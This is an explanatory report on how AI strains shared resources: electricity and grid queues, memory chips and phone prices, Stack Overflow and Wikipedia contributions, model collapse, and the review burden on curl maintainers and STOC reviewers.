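The largest operators are investing now rather than waiting. The IEA reports that leading data-center companies planned to increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026, to $715 billion, which is more than the entire U.S. energy sector invested in 2024. The spending figures fit several explanations. Operators may fear losing a head start, expect equipment to get more expensive, or be earning so much now that they would lose too much by delaying. In the example, first-year earnings are 200, and building at once would be right if they exceeded 373.

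### Electricity and the queue for the grid

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. In November 2026, it projected roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

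Three percent of the world's electricity is a small share, but the demand is concentrated in a few places. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If they all ran at full power for a year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

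Higher electricity prices encourage companies to build power plants, but the new supply arrives slowly. The IEA gives typical waits of two to three years for a transformer and around five years for a gas turbine. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. In Texas, requests for large grid connections, about three quarters of them for data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts.

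Many of those projects will never be built. The IEA also notes that developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first, then fill their buildings with servers gradually. The spare capacity gives the developer an option to expand, but a factory farther back in the queue may wait years for capacity that nobody is using. Grid capacity is a flow, so what goes unused in one year can't be saved for later. Some regulators now ask for larger deposits or connect whichever project is ready first. Others offer quicker connections to customers who agree to use less power when the grid is strained.

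Whether data centers raise other people's electricity bills depends on the local grid. If supply is already tight, they can force a utility to pay for new plants and lines. But the IEA says data centers can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs.

Electricity contracts also differ in how much power they leave for others. A contract for the output of an existing plant adds no supply, so other customers have to find power elsewhere. A contract with a plant that would not otherwise exist adds supply, and the plant could serve other customers if the buyer left. By the end of 2025, data-center companies had agreements linked to 45 gigawatts of planned small nuclear reactors, although the IEA does not expect the first ones before about 2030.

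Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by building gas-fired plants on their own sites. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants by 2030. To be reliable without the grid, such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and the plants are of little use to anyone else unless someone later connects them to the grid.

Local opposition has also slowed construction. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 U.S. projects with planned investment of $98 billion. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. A data center will stay in a town for decades once it is built, whereas the town can usually reverse a refusal later. But the developer may have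 gone to another town by then, so towns can face the same pressure to act first as the companies do.

### Memory and the price of a phone

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that manufacturers stack beside the processor. Making a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. By 2027 the leading AI systems will each include more than 1,000 gigabytes, up from less than 150 in 2023. The memory for one of these systems will take factory capacity that could have made about 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 375 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

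Manufacturers' stocks of memory fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later. *DRAM Deficit*, an article from the University of Southern California, reports that some AI hardware companies have secured chips as far ahead as 2028. Helium shortages after the strikes on Qatar added another risk for chip factories.

Buyers of cheap phones have lost the most. Companies sold more than 360 million phones for under $150 in 2025. *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argues that memory has become too expensive for phones at that price to make money. Such phones account for nearly 60% of sales in Africa and 30% in India. IDC expected some buyers to keep their old phones longer or buy used ones, and others to go back to phones without apps. Small manufacturers have also suffered, because large ones can commit to bigger orders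 and get memory first.

In February IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 12.9% in 2026, but the third-quarter drop was larger. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts shipments at 255.3 million, about 72 million fewer than a year earlier, and attributes the fall to memory costs. Rojas (2026), in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*, reports a separate estimate by Counterpoint Research of a 20% fall, with only Apple and Samsung gaining market share. Some of the fall may be because manufacturers had rushed to ship phones in late 2025 before prices rose.

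### Optical fiber and the life of a chip

If AI companies are building too much, others may benefit later. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it the next year for $250 million. The investors lost their money, but much of the spare fiber later carried streaming video and cloud computing traffic.

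The usual reply is that chips age much faster than fiber. A cable can last for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment that sends and receives light at each end, but they can't upgrade an old chip that way.

The useful life of AI chips is uncertain. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in its accounts, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta raised its own estimate to five and a half. These are managers' judgments, and a chip can keep working long after it stops being worth running. Owners have a reason to keep old chips when chips are scarce, but to replace them early when electricity is scarce, because a newer chip does more with the same power.

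A project's lifespan greatly affects how much it must earn each year. At 10% interest, a data centre that costs 1,600 must earn 145 a year to break even if it lasts forever, and 384 a year if it lasts five years.

The fiber comparison works better for the rest of the build-out. Power plants, transmission lines and substations last for decades and can serve almost anyone. But they account for a small part of the cost. The IEA says that an AI data center can cost five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant, so even a new nuclear plant to supply it would add only 10% to 20% to the cost. The buildings may also need expensive refitting, because a hall designed for the servers of 2020 could not power or cool many of the new ones. The power density of AI servers was 11 times as high in 2025 as in 2020, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027.

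A crash would probably make used AI chips very cheap, which would help universities and small companies, but only for a few years.

### What would remain if the demand disappeared

One way to tell foreclosure from ordinary competition is to ask what other people could do if AI companies stopped buying tomorrow. Memory manufacturers would make more memory for phones and PCs again, and prices would fall. Turbine and transformer makers would sell to other customers. These shortages therefore come from ordinary competition, and new supply should ease them even if AI demand continues, though a new chip factory takes about two years to build. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, and IDC doesn't expect phone sales to recover before 2028.

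Ordinary competition can still do lasting harm. Someone who could not afford a phone in 2026 may be able to buy one in 2028, but will not get back two years of using it. That loss is a reason to care about who is priced out, and perhaps to help them, but it does not justify keeping chips idle, because nobody else can use the memory in an idle chip.

Reserving a grid connection temporarily forecloses its use by others. If AI demand disappeared, the wires would still be useful, but a developer might keep its reserved connection while others waited. Higher prices will not necessarily solve this, because a queue allocates connections by date and paperwork as well as by willingness to pay. Regulators can shorten the delay by taking back unused capacity.

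The fuel burned to power data centres and the carbon dioxide released would not be recovered. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. This is the clearest irreversible loss, but its size depends on how the electricity is generated. A data centre that ran on new wind or nuclear power would cause much less of it.

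Utilities' spending is harder to classify. If a utility builds a power plant for a data centre that closes early, the plant can still serve other customers, but those customers may have to pay for capacity they do not need. A contract that requires the developer to pay for the plant even if it leaves would put that loss on the developer, which chose not to wait.

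## Public websites and data used to train AI

Text is non-rival, so when a company copies a web page to train a model, the page remains available to other readers. The Hotelling rule and the fishery model therefore do not apply to the copying itself, and any lasting damage has to come from what people do afterwards.

The servers that deliver the pages are rival, however. Wikipedia keeps popular articles in caches, which handle many human requests at low cost. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, also request obscure articles, and more of those requests reach the main data center. According to slides by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, bots make 35% of page views but cause 65% of the most expensive traffic. Bots therefore cause about three and a half times as much expensive traffic per page view as people do. The foundation can deal with this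 problem by buying servers or charging the heaviest users.

Other kinds of harm are harder to fix. People may stop visiting a site and contributing to it. Owners may close their sites to everybody to keep AI companies out. Machine-written text may also get mixed into the human writing that people collect later.

### Stack Overflow since 2022

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured what happened to Stack Overflow after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper compared it with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. It used a Russian and a Chinese programming site because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country, and two mathematics sites because the free version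 of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time.

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, posting was down 15% on average over those six months and 25% by the end. The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. Votes per post hardly changed, and experts cut back about as much as newcomers, so ChatGPT was replacing more than poor or repetitive questions.

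Those results cover only the beginning of the decline. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly question counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. If it had kept falling by the same amount each month, there would still have been 66,000 questions in September 2026, or 82,000 if it had kept falling by the same percentage. Something else must have reduced the number after 2022, and AI assistants are the obvious candidate.

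They may not be the whole explanation, since these counts have no comparison group. KIberblick reports that many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions quickly and its harsh tone toward beginners. Moderators and contributors also went on strike against the company that runs the site. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) treats the strike as a clash between a platform's policies and its community's values.

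In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which questions disappeared first. They used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Most of the loss of easy questions was in popular topics, where models had the most text to learn from.

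If the shares reported by Han and colleagues held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI has spared the more complex knowledge, but their percentages are shares of a total that was falling sharply. The loss of basic questions probably matters less, because the site already had answers to many of them.

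The evidence conflicts on which contributors are leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience, measured by the number of earlier posts. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be right, because reputation depends on how other users rate a contributor's posts as well as on the number of posts.

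AI can also help people contribute. An article from the University of Florida describes a study in which Stack Overflow users who wrote answers with AI tools produced almost 17% more answers a day than those who did not, although heavy reliance on the tools reduced participation. That gain is small compared with the fall in questions. On GitHub, where programmers share code, *Coding Alone?* found that how much people produce is now less closely linked to how much they take part in public exchange. Discussion sites seem to have been less affected, and Han and colleagues note that Reddit has had no comparable decline.

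A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot in seconds is better off. But an answer posted on a public website also helped strangers who had the same problem years later, and comments often warned them if it no longer worked in a newer version. A chatbot's answer usually stays in one person's chat history. The person asking has no reason to consider the loss to later readers, so there can be too few public answers even when everyone chooses sensibly.

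### Visits to Wikipedia

People viewed 8% fewer Wikipedia pages from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). The analytics company Similarweb estimates monthly visits fell 23% between 2022 and 2025. An article in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, cites that figure but says AI summaries are probably not the main cause, and describes a generational change instead. Some bots imitate people, so the number of human readers is uncertain.

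The staggered introduction of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, provides a cleaner test. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. After the US change, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

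Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from there, American visits from search fell by roughly 12% to 14%. The comparison would also pick up anything else that drew English readers away after May 2024, such as faster adoption of chatbots. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives an earlier estimate of about 15% for English Wikipedia as a whole, but the newer figure of 5% is the better guide. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

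Fewer visits matter to Wikipedia mainly if they lead to fewer editors and donors. The Wikimedia Foundation warned of this in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. If that ratio stayed the same, losing 5% of readers would mean about 14,000 fewer editors.

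The actual loss could be much smaller. AI summaries most easily replace visits by people who want a single fact, and those people are probably the least likely to start editing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its release. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker. The foundation nevertheless calls the decline structural. It hopes to keep the fall in page views from Google under 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026).

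Wikipedia's content may reach more people than its website does. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people use it in some form, including through search engines and chatbots, but it based this figure on an assumption about how many people use search engines rather than on a count. Measuring Wikipedia's value only by website visits leaves out the people who read its content elsewhere.

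### How long a site stays useful

A site can go on being useful for years after people stop contributing. Take an invented site that gains 365,000 useful answers a year, while 10% of its answers go out of date each year. The stock stops growing when gains and losses are equal, at 365,000/0.10 = 3.65 million answers. If contributions fall by a quarter, to 273,750 a year, it sinks toward 273,750/0.10, or about 2.74 million. After t years, the number of useful answers, in millions, is

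S = 2.74 + 0.91 × 0.9ᵗ

Half of the fall takes about seven years.

This calculation assumes that contributions do not depend on the size of the site. In reality, many people find a site through its old answers and then write new ones. Suppose that half of the original contributions come about in this way, in proportion to the number of useful answers. Annual contributions are then 182,500 + 0.05S, with S now counted in single answers, and the site again settles at 3.65 million. If AI cuts both parts by a quarter, contributions become 136,875 + 0.0375S. These equal the losses of 0.10S only when

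S = 136,875 / (0.10 − 0.0375) = 2.19 million

The site eventually loses 40% of its useful answers instead of 25%.

| Years after the fall | A quarter fewer contributions | The same, if old answers attract new contributors | No contributions at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.65 million | 3.65 million | 3.65 million |
| 1 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 1.75 |
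| 20 | 2.85 | 2.59 | 0.44 |

For the first three years, the site looks almost the same whether or not old answers attract new contributors, although the eventual losses are very different. Even if everyone stopped contributing immediately, nearly three quarters of the answers would still be useful after three years. The two-period model assumes that news arrives in time to affect the decision, but anyone who waits for the answers to get noticeably worse will learn this late. The number of new contributions is therefore a better warning sign.

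The decline in this example is reversible, because the stock recovers if contributors return, but recovery is as slow as the decline. The newest fields would suffer first because their answers go out of date fastest. An explanation of a basic algorithm may be good for decades, while advice about a new software library may be wrong within a year.

### Closed websites, licenses and payments

To stop AI companies from using their pages, website owners can list the pages crawlers should not visit in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, or prohibit copying in their terms of use. They can also block particular visitors or require everyone to log in. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited such restrictions and described a rapid decline of the "AI data commons".

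These measures often block the wrong users. A login page stops students and archives as well as AI companies, and robots.txt stops only crawlers that respect it. Computing reports that some scrapers imitate human visitors to get past Wikipedia's defenses. A cautious university researcher may therefore lose access to a site while a less scrupulous company keeps copying it.

A site's owner also has less to lose by closing it if AI summaries have already drawn away many of its readers. A public page can bring in advertising money, new subscribers or volunteers, which the owner gives up by hiding it. In a survey cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, premium publishers reported that visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier.

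AI companies gain a kind of private archive of chatbot conversations as public sites shrink. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that these conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot. The knowledge still exists, but the company controls access to it and can learn which answers worked, while its competitors and the public cannot.

A license can give a website's owner a reason to keep it running. Wikimedia charges companies such as Google and Meta and limits some scrapers' access, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's text for free, so the companies are paying for fast and reliable delivery. Their fees can cover the servers their crawlers burden. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski, 2026) goes further and proposes collective investment and new rules for reuse.

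Whether payments restore contributions depends on why people contribute. OpenAI made an agreement in 2024 to use Stack Overflow's content, but the number of questions posted each month fell from 17,915 that December to 969 less than two years later. The number might have fallen faster without the agreement, so the decline doesn't prove that licensing fails. But paying the company doesn't reward the volunteers who write answers or bring them readers.

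Reddit's experience suggests that links from AI summaries may matter as much to a site as payment for its data. Reddit has a data agreement with Google, and AI Overviews cite it more often than most sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments, and more people commenting, in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. An AI summary can apparently bring a site new contributors if it sends people to a discussion they want to join. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) looks for other arrangements that could sustain both language models and forums.

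Stack Overflow's owners are trying to change the site's role. A company executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that developers now ask more advanced questions and visit the site to check AI-generated answers. In the company's latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions. The company has also opened a test version of an exchange where AI agents share and verify solutions. If the solutions work and remain public, the exchange could replace some of what people no longer write.

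### Expected closures and the green paradox

Announcing a restriction in advance can speed up the activity it is meant to limit. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policy can have this effect, which he called the green paradox. Suppose an oil field's owner can make a $100 profit on some oil today or $105 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. The two options are worth the same to the owner, as under the Hotelling rule. If the government announces a $10 tax on that oil starting next year, waiting will bring only $95, so the owner sells today. A policy meant to reduce emissions may therefore increase them before it takes effect.

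An AI company that expects a website to close next year has a similar but weaker reason to copy it now. The owner of the oil can sell it only once, so selling today means giving up next year's sale. Copying a page today does not stop a company from copying the updated version next year, so the company had little to gain by waiting even before it heard about the closure. The expected closure should change its behavior only if copying is expensive or if it was not sure it would ever need the page.

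Hurried copying could also overload servers and persuade other owners to close their sites sooner, which would give AI companies another reason to hurry. It would not use up the text, and the copies could even be useful later if the original site disappeared and whoever held them was willing to share.

Expected closures may have sped up scraping, but this is a conjecture. The Pew Research Center reports that bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, and the foundation describes the growth in bot traffic as unprecedented. But more companies are training models, and chatbots also fetch pages while they answer questions, so traffic could have grown even if no one expected closures. A proper test would check whether, in the weeks before access ended, crawlers visited sites that had announced restrictions more often than similar sites that had not.

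### Training on the output of other models

Later models may learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, but Han and colleagues note that enforcement was imperfect. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) studies the spread of words typical of language models across Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow.

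In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term *model collapse* for the decline that occurs when each new model trains on the previous one's output. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) summarizes the result as showing that the decline is inevitable if developers use no other data. Suppose, for example, that one programming answer in a thousand mentions a rare error, and a simple model that can only reproduce what it has seen learns from 1,000 answers. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them mentions the error. In that case, neither this model nor any later model that learns only from its output will ever mention it. Real language models can generalize, so they lose information less mechanically.

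This kind of loss is irreversible only if people throw away the original answers. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoid collapse if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

Suppose that each model estimates a single number, such as the average length of a human answer, from n examples. Individual answers vary around the true average with variance σ². The first model's estimate has a random error e₁ with variance σ²/n. The model then generates n new examples centered on its estimate.

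If the second model learns only from these, it inherits the first error and adds one of its own, e₂. After G generations, the total error is e₁ + e₂ + … + e_G, and its variance is

G × σ²/n

This grows without limit. If the second model instead averages the old and new examples together, the new error counts only half as much, because half of the examples are still the original ones. In the third generation, the new error counts for a third, and so on. The total error is then e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + …, and its variance is

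(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × σ²/n

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so a typical error is at most 28% larger than the first model's, however many generations follow. This limit holds even if nobody labels which examples came from people and the original examples shrink to a tiny fraction of the total.

Researchers still disagree about how far this reassurance extends, partly because they mean different things by "collapse". *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that errors generally persist in mixed data unless the share of synthetic data shrinks toward zero. It compared mixed data with an equal amount of purely human data, so each synthetic example replaced a human one. *Position* (2025) argues that keeping old data prevents errors from growing without limit, even as the human share approaches zero. Both can be true, because a model can stay stable across generations and still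 be worse than one trained only on human data.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating data prevents collapse if the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models collapse despite it. The paper considers data that nobody corrects. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and discard many bad examples before training on them, but false claims about history are harder to catch automatically. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) surveys methods developers can use to limit collapse.

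Old data can keep a model from forgetting what people knew in 2022, but it contains nothing about software released in 2026. Developers can supply some of the missing information from manuals and by running the software. KIberblick observes that it is still an open question whether this can replace reports from people who have used the software for months.

### Which losses people could reverse

The closure of a site is the easiest loss to reverse, because the owner can reopen it by changing a setting. But if a page changed or disappeared while its owner was blocking archives, the old version may be lost for good, like vented helium. Owners could prevent much of this loss by letting archives in even when they exclude AI companies, perhaps on the condition that the copies stay private for some years.

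Dated copies of human writing are also worth keeping, in case other collections fill up with machine-written text. Saving text is far cheaper than saving helium, because people can still use the text now. Even a small chance that the copies will prove valuable can justify the cost of storing them. Researchers have already used public copies of Stack Overflow's posts, so its older answers do not depend on the website's survival.

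Answers that nobody writes down are harder to recover. A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot could still publish the solution the next day, but may not remember it in five years. Communities are harder still to recover, because restoring a server does not bring back its users. A thousand questions a month may be enough to keep a smaller Stack Overflow alive. The counts have stayed near that level since August 2026, but three months is too short to show that the decline has stopped. Wikipedia is in a much stronger position, with hundreds of thousands of editors. But according to the foundation's plan, its most active volunteers are not being replaced quickly enough. It would be easier to recruit successors while those volunteers are still there to train them.

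## Human attention: feeds, software maintainers and peer reviewers

A volunteer who spends an hour checking an AI-written bug report can't use that hour for anything else, whereas an AI company can copy a web page without taking it from anyone. Attention is therefore rival. Like computing time, however, it is a flow, so wasting an hour today does not reduce the hours available tomorrow.

People can suffer lasting losses in the things they build by paying attention. Doctors keep a skill by practicing it, and readers form habits. A reviewer who has read too many bad papers may stop trusting unknown authors, or stop reviewing. Skill, trust and willingness to volunteer behave more like stocks, because they can take years to build and are slow to recover.

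### When reports cost almost nothing to send

Take an invented example. A maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of software, has time to read 20 bug reports a week. At first 20 arrive, 10 of them useful, and the maintainer finds all 10. Then AI tools raise the number of reports to 200, of which 12 are useful. The maintainer still reads 20, chosen at random, and on average finds

20 × 12/200 = 1.2

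The tools have produced two more useful reports, but the maintainer finds about nine fewer.

Suppose the project pays $500 for a useful report, and a careless sender's reports are useful 1% of the time. Each report has a 10% chance of being among the 20 that the maintainer reads, so it earns the sender 0.1 × 0.01 × $500 = $0.50 on average. Nobody would spend two hours writing a report for 50 cents. But if an AI agent can write one for 10 cents, the sender makes an average profit of 40 cents and has a reason to keep sending reports.

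The maintainer's inbox is open to anyone, like the lake in Gordon's fishery model, so careless senders keep adding reports until the average report earns only what it costs to send. This happens at 1,000 reports a week, when each has a 2% chance of being read. If 1% of the extra 800 reports are useful, the week's total includes 20 useful reports, and the maintainer finds 0.4 of them on average.

A small deposit would change the senders' calculation. Suppose a sender pays a $5 deposit with each report and loses it only if the maintainer reads the report and rejects it. With 200 reports in the pile, a careless sender would lose an average of about 50 cents per report. That cancels the expected reward, so the sender is left with a loss of the 10 cents it cost to write the report. A careful sender whose reports are useful half the time would, on average, lose 25 cents of the deposit and earn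 $25.

### The curl project

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a security team of seven people who needed anything from a few hours to several days to assess a report.

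In 2025 much of what they received was invented, with AI-written reports describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did not help much, since they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. On February 1, 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

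Junk reports then almost disappeared, but the number of reports grew. By April, Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's team was confirming 15–16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so the end of curl's payments cannot be the whole explanation, and better AI models are a more likely one.

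| Period | Vulnerability reports sent to curl |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| May 2026 | More than one a day |
| July 2026 | Intake closed |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day |
| November 5, 2026 | 45 in one email |

The maintainer in the invented example reads a random sample and misses most of the useful reports. curl's maintainers try to read everything, which leaves them less time for other work. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on security reports. More accurate reports do not reduce the load, since higher-quality reports take longer to process, as Stenberg notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

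The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) says the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features, improving documentation and taking time off. They did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. Stenberg had feared that many saved-up reports would arrive in August, but according to his weekly report of August 8, only seven came in the first week, one of which described a confirmed vulnerability.

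The relief did not last. In October, about ten reports were arriving a day. The project limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI (Stenberg's weekly report, October 24). It also began handling all but the most serious reports in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this does not reduce the work per report, though more people may share it. Public handling also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

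Some readers have told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that the reports are mostly correct and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. But correct reports can still be unimportant, so although AI has made flaws easier to find, people still have to decide which ones matter. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and making the change recommended in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it described.

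### STOC 2027 and the growth in submissions

Peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid, face a similar increase in submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's public list shows 1,665 for 2027. The program committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader.

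STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried that it would have too many papers to discuss properly, and that some authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. It therefore limited each author to five submissions and made papers public with the authors' names.

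Authors must also record a 20 to 30 minute talk explaining their paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Making the video takes much less attention from someone who understands the paper than from someone who would have to learn it first. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, so it need not take any of their time.

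The committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The total was 1,665, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so exceeding the range does not show that they failed. Some of those submissions may also have dropped out because they had no video.

### Caps, fees and compulsory reviewing

A cap on papers per author reduces total submissions only if many authors would otherwise exceed it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) limited authors to 20 papers each for 2027, but its submissions still rose to 60,000 from 20,000 the year before, according to STOC's document. ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 papers in 2026, so the limit could hardly have prevented the growth.

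ICLR also lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 were papers of this kind, and around 40% of those came from people who had submitted several. The rule could therefore have removed less than 8% of that year's submissions. The organizers expected such papers to be much more common for 2027, so the rule may have had more effect then.

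Authors can also get around a cap. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that teams will take names off a paper rather than withhold it. ICLR's rule for newcomers gives them a reason to add a co-author who is qualified to review but did none of the work. The organizers say they are watching for this.

One advantage of caps is that they make authors choose which papers to submit. An author with ten papers worth from 1 to 10 points who may submit only five will send the best five, raising the average value from 5.5 to 8. This works only if authors know which of their papers are good. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) cites evidence from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. A cap won't deter an author whose only paper is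 bad, but a fee might.

There is little evidence so far on how well fees work. *California Management Review* introduced them in September 2026 after finding its caps insufficient. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a $100 charge for a conference paper if any of its authors appeared on another submission, with the proceeds going to support reviewers. A fee that deters a researcher on a small budget may not deter a wealthy laboratory.

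Other venues have tried to increase the supply of reviewing. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles papers for several conferences on language technology, requires many authors to review in return. Its letter, *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, acknowledges that many people were upset about their workload, partly because they had not realized that the limits they requested applied only to voluntary reviewing. Compulsory reviewing provides hours of reviewing but doesn't ensure that people review carefully.

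### Using AI to save attention

AI can also reduce the load. In the invented example, suppose a filter removes 90% of the useless reports and 10% of the useful ones. About 30 reports remain, 10.8 of them useful, and a maintainer who reads 20 finds 7.3 useful ones instead of 1.2. If the filter removes 95% of the useless reports, the maintainer finds 10.7, more than before AI. Such a filter would have helped curl in 2025, but it would help much less now because most of the reports describe real problems.

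*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Allowing reviewers limited AI help had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, and made reviews 5.5–7% longer. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers whom the conference had barred from using AI said they had used it anyway, so the experiment may understate AI's effect on reviews.

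Authors seem to benefit when AI checks a paper before they submit it. ICLR (2026) reports that 94% of participants in a STOC pilot found feedback from a Google tool helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Both figures reflect the opinions of people who chose to respond. Reviewers don't have to find errors that authors have already fixed, but easier checking could also encourage people to submit more papers.

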